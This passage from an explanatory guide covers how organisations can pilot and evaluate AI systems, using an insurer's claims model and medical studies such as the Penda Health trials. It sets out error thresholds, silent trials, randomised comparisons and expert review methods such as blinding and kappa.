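An absolute limit is easy to explain, but it can give odd results if it is set without considering how often people make errors. If people made serious errors in only 0.2% of claims, a limit of 0.5% would allow the insurer to replace them with a worse system. If people made serious errors in 5% of claims, the same limit would rule out a model with an error rate of 1%, even though it would make only a fifth as many.

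The second approach is to compare the model with the whole present human process, including any second check by a supervisor, since the insurer would be giving all of that up. A weak comparator makes almost any system look good. Wu and colleagues found that a hypothetical doctor who does nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, and every model they tested did better. This comparison is useful where patients would otherwise get no advice, but a clinic with good doctors needs a harder test.

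The third approach, non-inferiority, allows the model to be slightly worse than people, by no more than a stated margin. The condition is

AI error rate − human error rate < margin.

The insurer will know both rates only from samples, so the difference it observes could be below the margin by luck. It should require the upper confidence bound on the difference to be below the margin. This bound is the highest value compatible with the samples at a stated confidence, usually 95%. The number of outputs the insurer must check depends largely on how small the margin is.

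With a human error rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the model's rate could be almost 1.2%, or 480 serious errors a year, 80 more than people make now. The insurer might accept this if claimants got their money weeks sooner, but it should state the benefit that justifies the extra errors. It should also keep comparing new models with the original human rate. If it compared each one only with the last, five replacements could take the error rate from 1% to 2% without any failing the test.

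Finding no significant difference is not enough to show non-inferiority, because a study may be too small to detect a real difference. Mehri and colleagues found no significant difference in total scores (p = 0.34). They had also decided beforehand to treat two summaries as equivalent if their scores differed by less than two points. That threshold is closer to a non-inferiority margin, because they had to decide how large a difference matters.

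The insurer's own threshold requires the model to make no more than half as many serious errors as people do, which is much stricter than non-inferiority. One reason for this caution is that a model that misreads a policy term may do so in every claim where the term applies, while mistakes by different staff are more likely to be scattered.

### Measuring the human error rate

Comparing AI error rates with human ones requires a reliable human error rate. Asgari and colleagues report that their best workflows reduced major errors below the rates found in earlier studies of human note-taking. But those studies used different notes and reviewers, so the difference could come from how strictly each group of reviewers judged errors.

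*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing a model with physicians. Reviewers judged a physician's summary and a model's summary of each of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. They found an average of 2.91 errors per summary for the model and 1.82 for physicians. Without the physicians' figure, a hospital could not tell whether 2.91 was better or worse than its present standard. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, whole summaries had low average scores for both, at 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for physicians.

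If the insurer measures human and model errors in different ways, it can draw the wrong conclusion about which is more accurate. Suppose people make serious errors in 1% of claims, but the insurer's routine audits catch only 40% of these and so record a rate of 0.4%. A new expert panel, which catches 80% of errors, reviews the model's decisions. If the model's true error rate is 0.6%, the panel will record 0.48%, and the model will look worse than people although it is better. If the panel also reviews the human decisions, it will record 0.8% for people, and the model will correctly appear better.

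Using the same reviewers and rubric for staff and the model cancels out much of the measurement error, provided the reviewers spot both kinds of mistake equally well. They may miss more of the model's mistakes if its fluent prose makes them harder to notice. The claims each handles must also be similar. If staff keep the hard claims during the pilot and the model gets the easy ones, staff will look worse than they are.

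Using the same panel does not help in this way when the limit is absolute. In this example, the panel records an error rate of 0.48% for the model, below the insurer's threshold of 0.5%, but the true rate is 0.6%. Before relying on the result, the insurer needs an estimate of how many errors its panel misses.

### Thresholds as value judgements

One objection is that a threshold is a value judgement presented as a statistic. Sampling can show whether the model's error rate is below 0.5%, but not whether 200 serious errors a year are acceptable. The insurer, which chose that figure, gains from cheaper decisions, while claimants bear the wrongful refusals. Severity scales also involve judgement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their harm ratings are subjective and come mainly from specialists used to working in academic medical centres.

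Setting an error threshold requires judgement, even if the threshold is never written down. An insurer that cuts back review once its managers feel comfortable has still accepted some number of wrong decisions, but nobody knows how many. If the insurer writes the number down, a regulator or consumer group can ask why it is 200, or why paying an invalid claim counts the same as refusing a valid one.

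*IatroBench*, for example, registered its analysis plan in advance. All six models had average omission scores above zero, but the test specified in the plan gave a clear result for only five, and the paper reports this. Without a plan on record, the researchers could have left out the weaker result without readers knowing.

This defence only works if people outside the project see the document. The insurer should at least give its board and auditors the threshold and the reasons for it before the pilot starts, and it could ask a group that represents claimants to comment on how it ranks wrongful refusals.

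## Choosing a pilot design

The insurer has defined a serious error and set a threshold, and now needs a pilot to test whether the model meets it. The insurer can choose among six designs, which differ in exposure, meaning how much the system's outputs can affect people before someone checks them. The table starts with the designs with the least exposure. A randomised comparison comes last because it usually involves live use, but an organisation can combine it with any amount of review.

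| Design | Steps | What it can measure | What it can't measure | Cost and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | Run the system on closed cases and compare its outputs with known answers | Errors on old cases | Errors on current data; how staff respond | Cheapest; no risk to the public |
| Silent trial | Run the system on live cases and show the outputs to nobody | Errors on current cases | How staff respond | Expert time on top of normal work; nobody acts on correct warnings |
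| Pre-release review | An expert approves or corrects each output before it takes effect | Corrections and review time | Errors the reviewer misses | One review per output; low risk if reviewers are alert |
| Retrospective review | Outputs take effect and an expert checks each one later | Errors in real use | Anything missing from the record | One review per output; harm can come before the check |
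| Limited release | Switch the system on for some staff or some types of case | Practical problems and staff habits | Results for other staff and cases | Moderate cost; confines harm to a small group |
| Randomised comparison | Let chance decide which cases, staff or sites get the system | The system's effect on work and outcomes | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large | Usually the most expensive; risk depends on the review that goes with it |

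The main trade-off is between measuring the system cleanly and seeing how people use it. A silent trial can give an error rate unaffected by the outputs' influence on staff, because nobody sees them. For the same reason, it can't show how staff will behave with the tool. Pre-release review protects the public, but the reviewer sees the model's answer before deciding. A claims handler who would have refused a claim may approve it after reading a persuasive draft, and the insurer's log will record this as expert agreement with the model.

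Organisations therefore often use several designs in turn, with written rules for moving from one to the next.

### Tests on past cases

To test its model on past cases, the insurer could take 2,000 claims it closed last year, remove the decisions, and have the model draft new ones. It would then compare each draft with a reference answer, which comes from experts or from the later outcome. The files should contain only what the insurer knew when it made the original decision, because later documents, such as a letter about an appeal, may reveal the answer. The insurer should also leave out any claims it used to build or adjust the system.

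This test is easy to repeat whenever the model changes. Its main weakness is that reliable answers often exist only for an unusual set of cases. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, so the answer is known only for patients whose doctor ordered one, and they are more likely than other patients to have the disease.

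Suppose the model correctly flags 90% of people with the disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. Among 1,000 patients of whom 300 are ill, it flags 270 correctly and 70 wrongly, so 79% of its warnings are right. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 are ill, it flags 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only 32% are right. The insurer would have the same problem with fraud if it investigated only suspicious claims, because those would be the only claims it had checked for fraud.

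Joshi and colleagues also recommend off-policy evaluation, which uses past data to estimate what would have happened if people had acted on the system's advice. This goes further than counting errors, but it relies on assumptions that may not hold. For example, the estimate can be wrong if the original decisions depended on something staff never recorded.

### Silent trials

To run a silent trial, the organisation freezes the system, connects it to live data and stores each output with a time stamp. It later compares the outputs with the reference answers.

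Because staff don't see the outputs, the outputs can't influence the reference answers. Suppose a model predicts which patients will need surgery, and researchers judge it by whether surgeons operate. If the surgeons saw the predictions, some might operate because of them, and the model would seem more accurate than it is.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, it scored 0.90 for ranking kidneys that needed surgery above those that did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

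From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model silently on new patients, and its score fell to 0.50. It flagged all 523 kidneys as needing surgery, although only 136 did. It missed no child who needed surgery, so a team tracking only missed cases would have thought it was working perfectly.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Giving the model this information raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85.

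The team then retrained the model on both sets of data, so a fair test required new cases. In a second silent trial, on 711 kidneys, two versions of the model scored 0.91 and 0.92. They still wrongly flagged almost half of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

Joshi and colleagues argue that reviewing the differences between the two groups before the trial could have saved time and resources. This is good advice, but it depends on someone thinking to compare file formats, whereas a silent trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. The Toronto model was an image classifier that predates today's language models, but a claims system could fail in a similar way if its developers tested it on typed forms and customers sent photographs of handwritten ones.

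A drop in performance can also be less obvious. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports on a silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. From January to June 2024, a model predicted whether each of 1,052 heart patients would stay for up to three days or longer. It was right 88% of the time on the original test set and about 78% in the silent deployment.

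The share of wrong predictions rose from 12% in the test to 22% in live use, though Rigny and colleagues describe the live results as consistent with the test. The increase would matter to anyone using the model to plan beds. The model correctly identified 70% of short stays, down from 79%, and 82% of long stays, down from 91%.

The London hospital could learn the right answer just by waiting for each child to go home. For drafted letters or claim decisions, experts usually have to provide the reference answers, and their time is the main cost of a silent trial.

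Published silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. The articles differed in their terminology, their reasons for running the trial and what they reported. Most gave technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true for the patients in that setting, and the thoroughness of those checks varied. The articles also contained less about how people would interact with the system and whether those affected had been consulted.

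No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international project called CANAIRI is developing some. Until guidelines exist, if a vendor says its product has passed a silent trial, the buyer should ask which cases the trial covered, where the reference answers came from and what counted as passing.

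A silent trial can include some research on how people will use the system. The Toronto team measured how long its software took to give a prediction, which was less than a minute, and asked families what they thought of using AI in their care. But these results cannot show whether a busy doctor will follow a wrong prediction.

Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because nobody acts on the AI's warnings, even when they are correct. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in Penda Health's silent comparison group. The AI Consult tool had produced several red alerts, its most serious kind, calling for closer examination. Reviewers concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. Before a silent trial, an organisation should decide whether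 someone outside the team handling the cases will watch for urgent warnings, and when that person may step in.

### Pre-release review of every output

The expert compares each draft with the case file, and the organisation records the expert's decision, the reason and the time taken. These records show how much work the system saves and what kinds of mistake reviewers notice. Staff also get used to the system while a person still has to approve every output.

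Having experts review every draft is expensive. If the insurer's experts spent ten minutes on each of 40,000 drafts, the work would take almost 6,700 hours a year, or about four full-time reviewers. As at Garfield.Law, the number of corrections alone would also not give a reliable error rate.

Harmful advice can get past the people meant to judge it, as happened with an earlier version of Penda's tool. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report on the tool's use in 16 clinics from July to September 2024. Clinicians could accept or ignore its advice. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful advice in 115, or 7.8%. In 67 cases, the harmful advice appeared in the clinician's final notes.

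These clinicians were treating patients at the time, and a dedicated reviewer might have caught more. The tool also helped clinicians, and in 118 records its use fully removed a risk present in their original notes. But a log of which advice clinicians accepted would not have distinguished the helpful changes from the harmful ones, so Penda needed a second group of physicians to tell them apart.

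The insurer could get a cleaner measurement by choosing some claims at random and having handlers decide them before seeing the model's draft. This would take more time per claim, but it would show the handlers' judgment before the model could influence it.

### Retrospective review

Retrospective review gives customers faster answers than pre-release review but takes as much expert time. It suits outputs that the organisation can fully reverse, such as the category assigned to an incoming email.

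The risk depends partly on how quickly reviewers work. The insurer receives about 770 claims a week. If the model made serious errors in 1% of them and the review ran four weeks behind, about 30 people would receive seriously wrong decisions before anyone began to find the errors.

Who does the review can also change the result. Penda's own quality team audited 100 randomly chosen uses of its early tool and rated none of the 99 it could score as harmful. The later panel found that the tool gave harmful advice 7.8% of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 99 cases would be about one in 3,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The two groups may have defined harm differently, or the tool or the cases may have changed between the reviews.

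Reviewers also know only what is in the record. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested whether this matters at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then wrote a revised plan after feedback from a language model. Neither plan took effect. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without being told which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written records.

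The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the model's feedback reduced this by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found errors in 93% of the original plans. By their assessment, the error rate fell by only 4 points with the feedback, which could easily have been due to chance. Laboratory tests across the whole study did not show a clear benefit either. With the model's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more anaemia and urinary infection tests that did, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

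The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site physicians had judged the original plan especially harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans, so the sample was not random. Much of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have had a better sense of which patients would benefit from more aggressive treatment. The study cannot establish which group was right, but it shows that the measured benefit can depend on who reviews the work and what they know about the case. An insurer could guard against this by directly inspecting the damaged car or home in a small random sample of claims.

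The Nigerian design also avoids the main trade-off, because it showed how staff respond to the system without letting the system affect anyone's care. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback, and said after 95% of visits that it had helped them provide better care. Yet they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's. A silent trial could not have shown this, but the Nigerian design requires two professionals to handle every case.

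### Limited release

In a limited release, the organisation switches the system on for a few staff, one office or one type of case. It sets an end date, watches for problems and keeps the old process ready. Software companies call a similar practice canarying.

The benefit is that the pilot shows how people actually work. Penda gave the current version of AI Consult to half of its clinicians in January 2025 and treated the first month as an induction period. A red alert appeared as a pop-up that clinicians had to acknowledge but could then ignore. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, whose clinicians saw no alerts. Penda's staff checked the alerts and found them generally good, so the problem was that clinicians were not acting on them.

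Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the tool's advice came too late. Penda asked them to write notes during the visit, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

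Results from a limited release may not apply elsewhere. If the insurer starts with its most enthusiastic handlers and simple travel claims, it will learn little about how other handlers will deal with injury claims. Comparing the results with the previous month can also mislead, because a storm may have changed the mix of claims.

Published evidence from live use is still limited. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for peer-reviewed studies of how medical AI performs and is overseen after development. They included only 18, and not all involved live use. Some examined outputs that did not guide care, and others studied governance or ways of monitoring a model.

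### Randomised comparison

In a randomised comparison, the organisation chooses at random where to use the system. If the groups with and without the system are large enough, they will be similar in other ways, so a difference in results is probably due to the system. Joshi and colleagues favour measuring the effect on patients because an accurate prediction is useful only if it leads someone to make a better decision. They acknowledge that randomised trials are expensive.

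The organisation has to choose whether to randomise individual cases, the staff who decide them or whole offices. If the insurer randomised claims, the same handler would work both with and without the model, and might apply what they learned from its drafts to the claims they handle without it. Randomising handlers reduces this problem, and randomising offices reduces it further. But claims decided by the same handler tend to resemble one another, so when handlers are randomised, each claim adds less information and the insurer needs more claims.

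#### The 2025 Penda study

Penda's 2025 study is one of the largest live comparisons of care with and without a language-model tool. At each of 15 clinics in Nairobi, Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits from January 30 to April 18, 2025, and the 49 without it handled 18,990.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After the induction month, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every kind:

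| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

By the paper's estimate, the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the relative reduction, this implies that the treatment error rate fell from about 57% to 49%. Rates this high mean the raters must have counted many problems that would not be serious errors under a definition like the insurer's.

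The raters often disagreed. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement on whether an error was present scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference between groups look smaller, so it probably did not create the improvement, but it does make the error rates less reliable.

A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better records rather than better care. The clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0) and received coaching that the others did not. The study measured the combined effect of the tool, the coaching and any extra time.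 In the induction month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and not statistically significant.

Patients' own reports did not show a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. More than 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

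#### The later trial

A second trial at Penda measured patient outcomes more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know the patients' group assignments called them on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

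Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the effect was not statistically significant. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that only gives advice. They estimate that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The model cost only about four cents per patient, so most of the cost of a larger trial would be paying people to enrol patients, call them and judge the results.

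As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, they were more likely to find these clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000 alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232.

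The trial had some contamination, meaning the control group was partly exposed to the tool. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could exchange ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access. Both problems would tend to make the groups look more alike. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in designing or analyzing the study.

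Together, the Nigerian and Kenyan studies are good evidence that these tools improved written records, but much weaker evidence that they improved patients' health. The studies tested older models, so a current one might do better. An insurer running a similar comparison should measure an outcome that matters to claimants, such as how many decisions are overturned on appeal, rather than rely only on how well the letters read.

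#### Stepped introduction

An organisation that cannot introduce a system everywhere at once can use a stepped-wedge design, which randomises the order in which sites receive it. Suppose the insurer has four offices. All of them work without the model for two months, and then they start using it one at a time, two months apart, in an order drawn by lot. The comparison takes ten months if the last office also uses the model for two months.

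Each office provides results from before and after the change. Every office eventually gets the system, which can make the design easier to accept than one that leaves some offices out. The design also suits an organisation that can train only one office at a time.

The main difficulty is that more offices use the model as time passes. If the last offices start in winter, when storms bring harder claims, the model may appear to cause more errors. Analysts therefore need to compare offices with and without the model during the same months, and allow for existing differences between them. With only four offices, this comparison would be imprecise.

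A model update can spoil the comparison too, because offices that start later will be testing a different system. The insurer should keep the same version throughout if it can. It should also be willing to stop after the first office if the results are bad, even if the next office is due to start.

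## Setting up the expert review

Most pilot designs depend on experts to decide which outputs are wrong. If the experts lack the right knowledge, want the project to succeed or apply different standards, the measured error rate will be unreliable however many outputs they check.

### Who should review

The organisation should choose reviewers it would trust to do the same work alone. At the insurer, this means handlers with authority to settle the type of claim they review, so a specialist in travel claims should not judge injury claims.

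The insurer should also record each reviewer's experience, which published evaluations often leave vague. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence for 36 approved AI products that analyse images of the eye. Most studies gave the profession of the people who set the reference answers, but many called them only "trained graders", "experienced graders" or "experts", without giving their years of experience or familiarity with the task.

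Reviewers also need to be independent of the vendor and the project team. Ong and colleagues found 131 studies evaluating the eye products, of which 50 (38%) were independent of the manufacturer. (The abstract gives 49, or 37%.) In 80 studies, at least one author had ties to the manufacturer. Ong and colleagues did not test whether these 80 studies reported better results, so their review does not show that the studies were biased. They also describe three attempts by researchers to compare several products directly, in which some manufacturers did not reply or withdrew. Buyers who want independent evidence may therefore have to produce it themselves.

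The insurer's head of audit, who has no stake in the launch date, could choose the reviewers and the cases. The vendor can explain how the system works, but should not select cases, see them in advance or help settle disputes about them. Reviewers from outside the company would be even more independent, but they would need time to learn its policies.

### Training on the rubric

A rubric is a written scoring guide. Two 2026 studies of chatbots' replies about mental health show how much agreement can vary between groups of trained experts.

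Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about safety when one was needed. The clinicians trained on the form first, and the researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations in case standards were drifting. Agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

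The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that in an earlier round of the same project, clinicians matched one another on only 36% to 48% of ratings, depending on the topic. These are raw percentages from different conversations, so they are not directly comparable with 0.77. Still, *VERA-MH* (2026) partly attributes the later agreement between clinicians and an automated judge to narrower questions and a more structured rubric.

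Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, got a much worse result. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then rated 360 replies on eight five-point scales, including empathy and correctness. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would mean that the ratings differed only because the replies did. The psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicide and self-harm than on replies about attention disorders.

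Interviews showed that some of the reviewers' disagreement was principled. One scale rated how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded users they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which reflects neither view.

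Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would have removed such differences. But an organisation can choose one rule and ask everyone to apply it. If the insurer's reviewers disagree about whether a refusal letter must mention the right to appeal, the head of audit should decide and add the answer to the rubric. Reviewers could mark the same 50 old claims separately, compare their answers, clarify the rubric and then mark another 50.

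Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and may have shared habits as well as training. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds. The two studies also measured agreement differently, so the rubric alone may not explain the difference in their levels of agreement.

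### Hiding who wrote the output

Reviewers may judge the same work differently if they think a machine wrote it. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) asked 60 translation students to score two translations, one by a person and one by AI, and swapped the labels for half of the students. The students rated a translation more conservatively and revised it more heavily if it was labelled as AI work, even when the quality was equivalent. Professionals might be less affected.

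Reviewers still guess who wrote an answer when the labels are removed. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) gave 43 mental health clinicians pairs of answers to readers' letters, one by a newspaper's expert and one by GPT-4. The researchers had removed signs of AI writing, such as bullet points, and the clinicians guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time, which is about chance. Yet they gave much higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. They may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have assumed that the answers they liked came from an expert.

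The insurer can put model drafts and staff decisions into the same template, remove names and time stamps, and mix them in random order. A queue might contain 400 model drafts and 200 recent staff decisions. Including the staff decisions lets the insurer measure the staff's error rate using the same reviewers who judge the model, but it gives them 200 more claims to review. The insurer can also plant known errors in the queue to test the reviewers.

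After judging each item, reviewers should guess whether AI or a person wrote it, so that the insurer can check whether the blinding worked. The insurer should compare their accuracy with the score they would get by always naming the more common source. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, experienced surgeons identified the source correctly in 79% of assessments. But ten of the 14 writers were AI tools, so always answering "AI" would have been right about 71% of the time.

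Blinding suits silent trials and later checks of a sample. In ordinary pre-release review, the reviewer knows that the draft came from the model.

### Answering first or marking the draft

In an answer-first review, the expert decides the case from the file without seeing the model's output, and someone then compares the two answers. In a marking review, the expert reads the output and looks for mistakes.

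Marking a model's answers tends to make the model look better than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 online workers labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, some alone and others with labels suggested by a model. Measured against each group's majority answers on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.47 with the people who had worked alone and 0.79 with those who had seen its suggestions. The labels were subjective and the workers were not specialists, so experts judging clearer questions might be influenced less.

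An expert who answers before seeing the model's output can't be influenced by it, but this order can make the model look worse than it is. The expert's mistakes count against the model, and so do differences between two acceptable answers. If an expert would pay $1,900 for a damaged kitchen and the model would pay $2,000, both amounts may be reasonable. The comparison should therefore count a difference as an error only if it meets the rubric's definition of one.

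Answering first also usually takes longer. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes to mark a draft and 25 to decide a claim from scratch, 400 claims take about 67 hours to mark and 167 hours to decide. But organisations should measure the difference, because in the study by Schroeder and colleagues, workers who saw suggestions were no faster than those who worked alone.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 physicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared answering before consulting the AI with using it from the start. Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case and finished with a score of 82%. Those who had the AI from the start took 631 seconds and scored 85%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial measured how well physicians worked with the AI, not how accurately they judged it, but it suggests that asking experts for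 their own answer first need not add much time when they have to produce a full answer anyway.

An expert's answer can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the AI's answer was biased towards the physician's when it received that answer with the case, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. In a pilot, the organisation should save the AI's output before giving the AI any expert's answer.

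The insurer could combine the two procedures. The expert would first record only whether to pay, how much, and which policy term decides the claim. The expert would then see the draft and mark it, without being able to change the first answer. This keeps an independent judgement on the points that matter most and still lets the expert catch a false statement in the letter. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, also showed people the model's labels only after they had chosen their own.

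### Double review and kappa

In double review, two experts judge the same output separately. This shows how consistent their judgements are, but simple agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag five of 100 outputs as seriously wrong, and two of the flagged outputs are the same:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 2 | 3 |
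| First reviewer accepts | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 of 100 outputs, mostly because both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If each reviewer flagged 5% of outputs at random, both would flag an output 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would accept it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and

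kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here, 94% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If each reviewer flagged 50 of the 100 outputs, and both flagged 47 of the same ones, they would still agree on 94, but kappa would be 0.88. The insurer should therefore publish the table as well as the kappa. It should also calculate kappa separately for each type of error, because some are harder to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models. Their agreement ranged from 0.80 on a quality called "Soothe" to 0.40 on one called "Endorse", measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

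Adjudication means settling disagreements between reviewers, and the choice of adjudicator can matter as much as the choice of reviewers. In the example, the reviewers disagree about six outputs. The measured error rate is 8% if a third expert decides that all six are wrong, and 2% if that expert accepts them all.

Ong and colleagues found several methods of settling disagreements in the eye studies, including discussion until the graders agreed, majority votes and a decision by a senior clinician. Discussion can bring out evidence that one reviewer missed, but a confident or senior colleague may simply prevail. A vote avoids this but needs at least three people. Whatever the method, the insurer should keep the original judgements, because they show how much the experts initially disagreed.

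### Why checking only disagreements is misleading

To save time, an organisation may have one expert review each output and send it to a second expert only if the first disagrees with the AI. Some of the eye studies with a single grader did this. The problem is that the second expert never reviews outputs where the first agreed with the AI, so the second review can raise measured agreement but cannot lower it.

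The FDA gives an example in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests. A new test and an older, imperfect one agree for 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A laboratory then uses a definitive test on the other nine people and finds that the new test was right about eight of them. If the laboratory corrects the older test's results to match the definitive test, agreement between the new and older tests rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

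But in this example the definitive result is known for all 220 people, and both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 on whom they agreed. The new test was therefore wrong about eight people in total, or 3.6%, not the 0.5% that the corrected figures suggest. Even settling the nine disagreements by tossing a coin would raise agreement to about 98% on average.

The remedy is to also send the second expert a random sample of the agreements, the drafts on which the first reviewer agreed with the model. Suppose the insurer's first reviewer disagrees with the model on 50 of 1,000 drafts, and a second expert finds that the model was wrong on 20 of them. Counting only those errors gives an error rate of 2%. The insurer then sends the second expert 190 of the other 950 drafts, chosen at random, and the expert finds four errors. The sample is a fifth of the agreements, so the insurer estimates that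 all 950 contain about 20 errors, which brings the total error rate to about 4%. An estimate based on four errors is imprecise, but without the sample the insurer would be assuming that the agreements contain no errors.

The second expert should not know which drafts are disputed or who gave which answer. Ideally, this expert should also have more time or better evidence than the first, such as an inspection of the damaged car. The FDA warns that if the deciding test is not a reference standard (the best available method), its results may provide little or no information about how well the new test performs.

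*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a laboratory test, describes another safeguard. An independent laboratory retested the samples that had conflicting results, without knowing what those results were. The researchers reported the retest results but did not use them to improve their main agreement figure. Readers of an agreement figure from an AI pilot, including Utah's for prescription renewals, should ask whether anyone also checked the cases counted as agreements.

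### When the system may be right

So far, the expert's answer has mostly served as the standard. This is misleading if the system is better than the experts. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of claims and the reviewer on 4%, always on different claims, so they disagree on 5%. If the insurer counts every disagreement as the model's error, it will report an error rate five times the true one. The FDA notes that poor agreement could mean the new test is either better or worse than the old one, and that statistics cannot show which.

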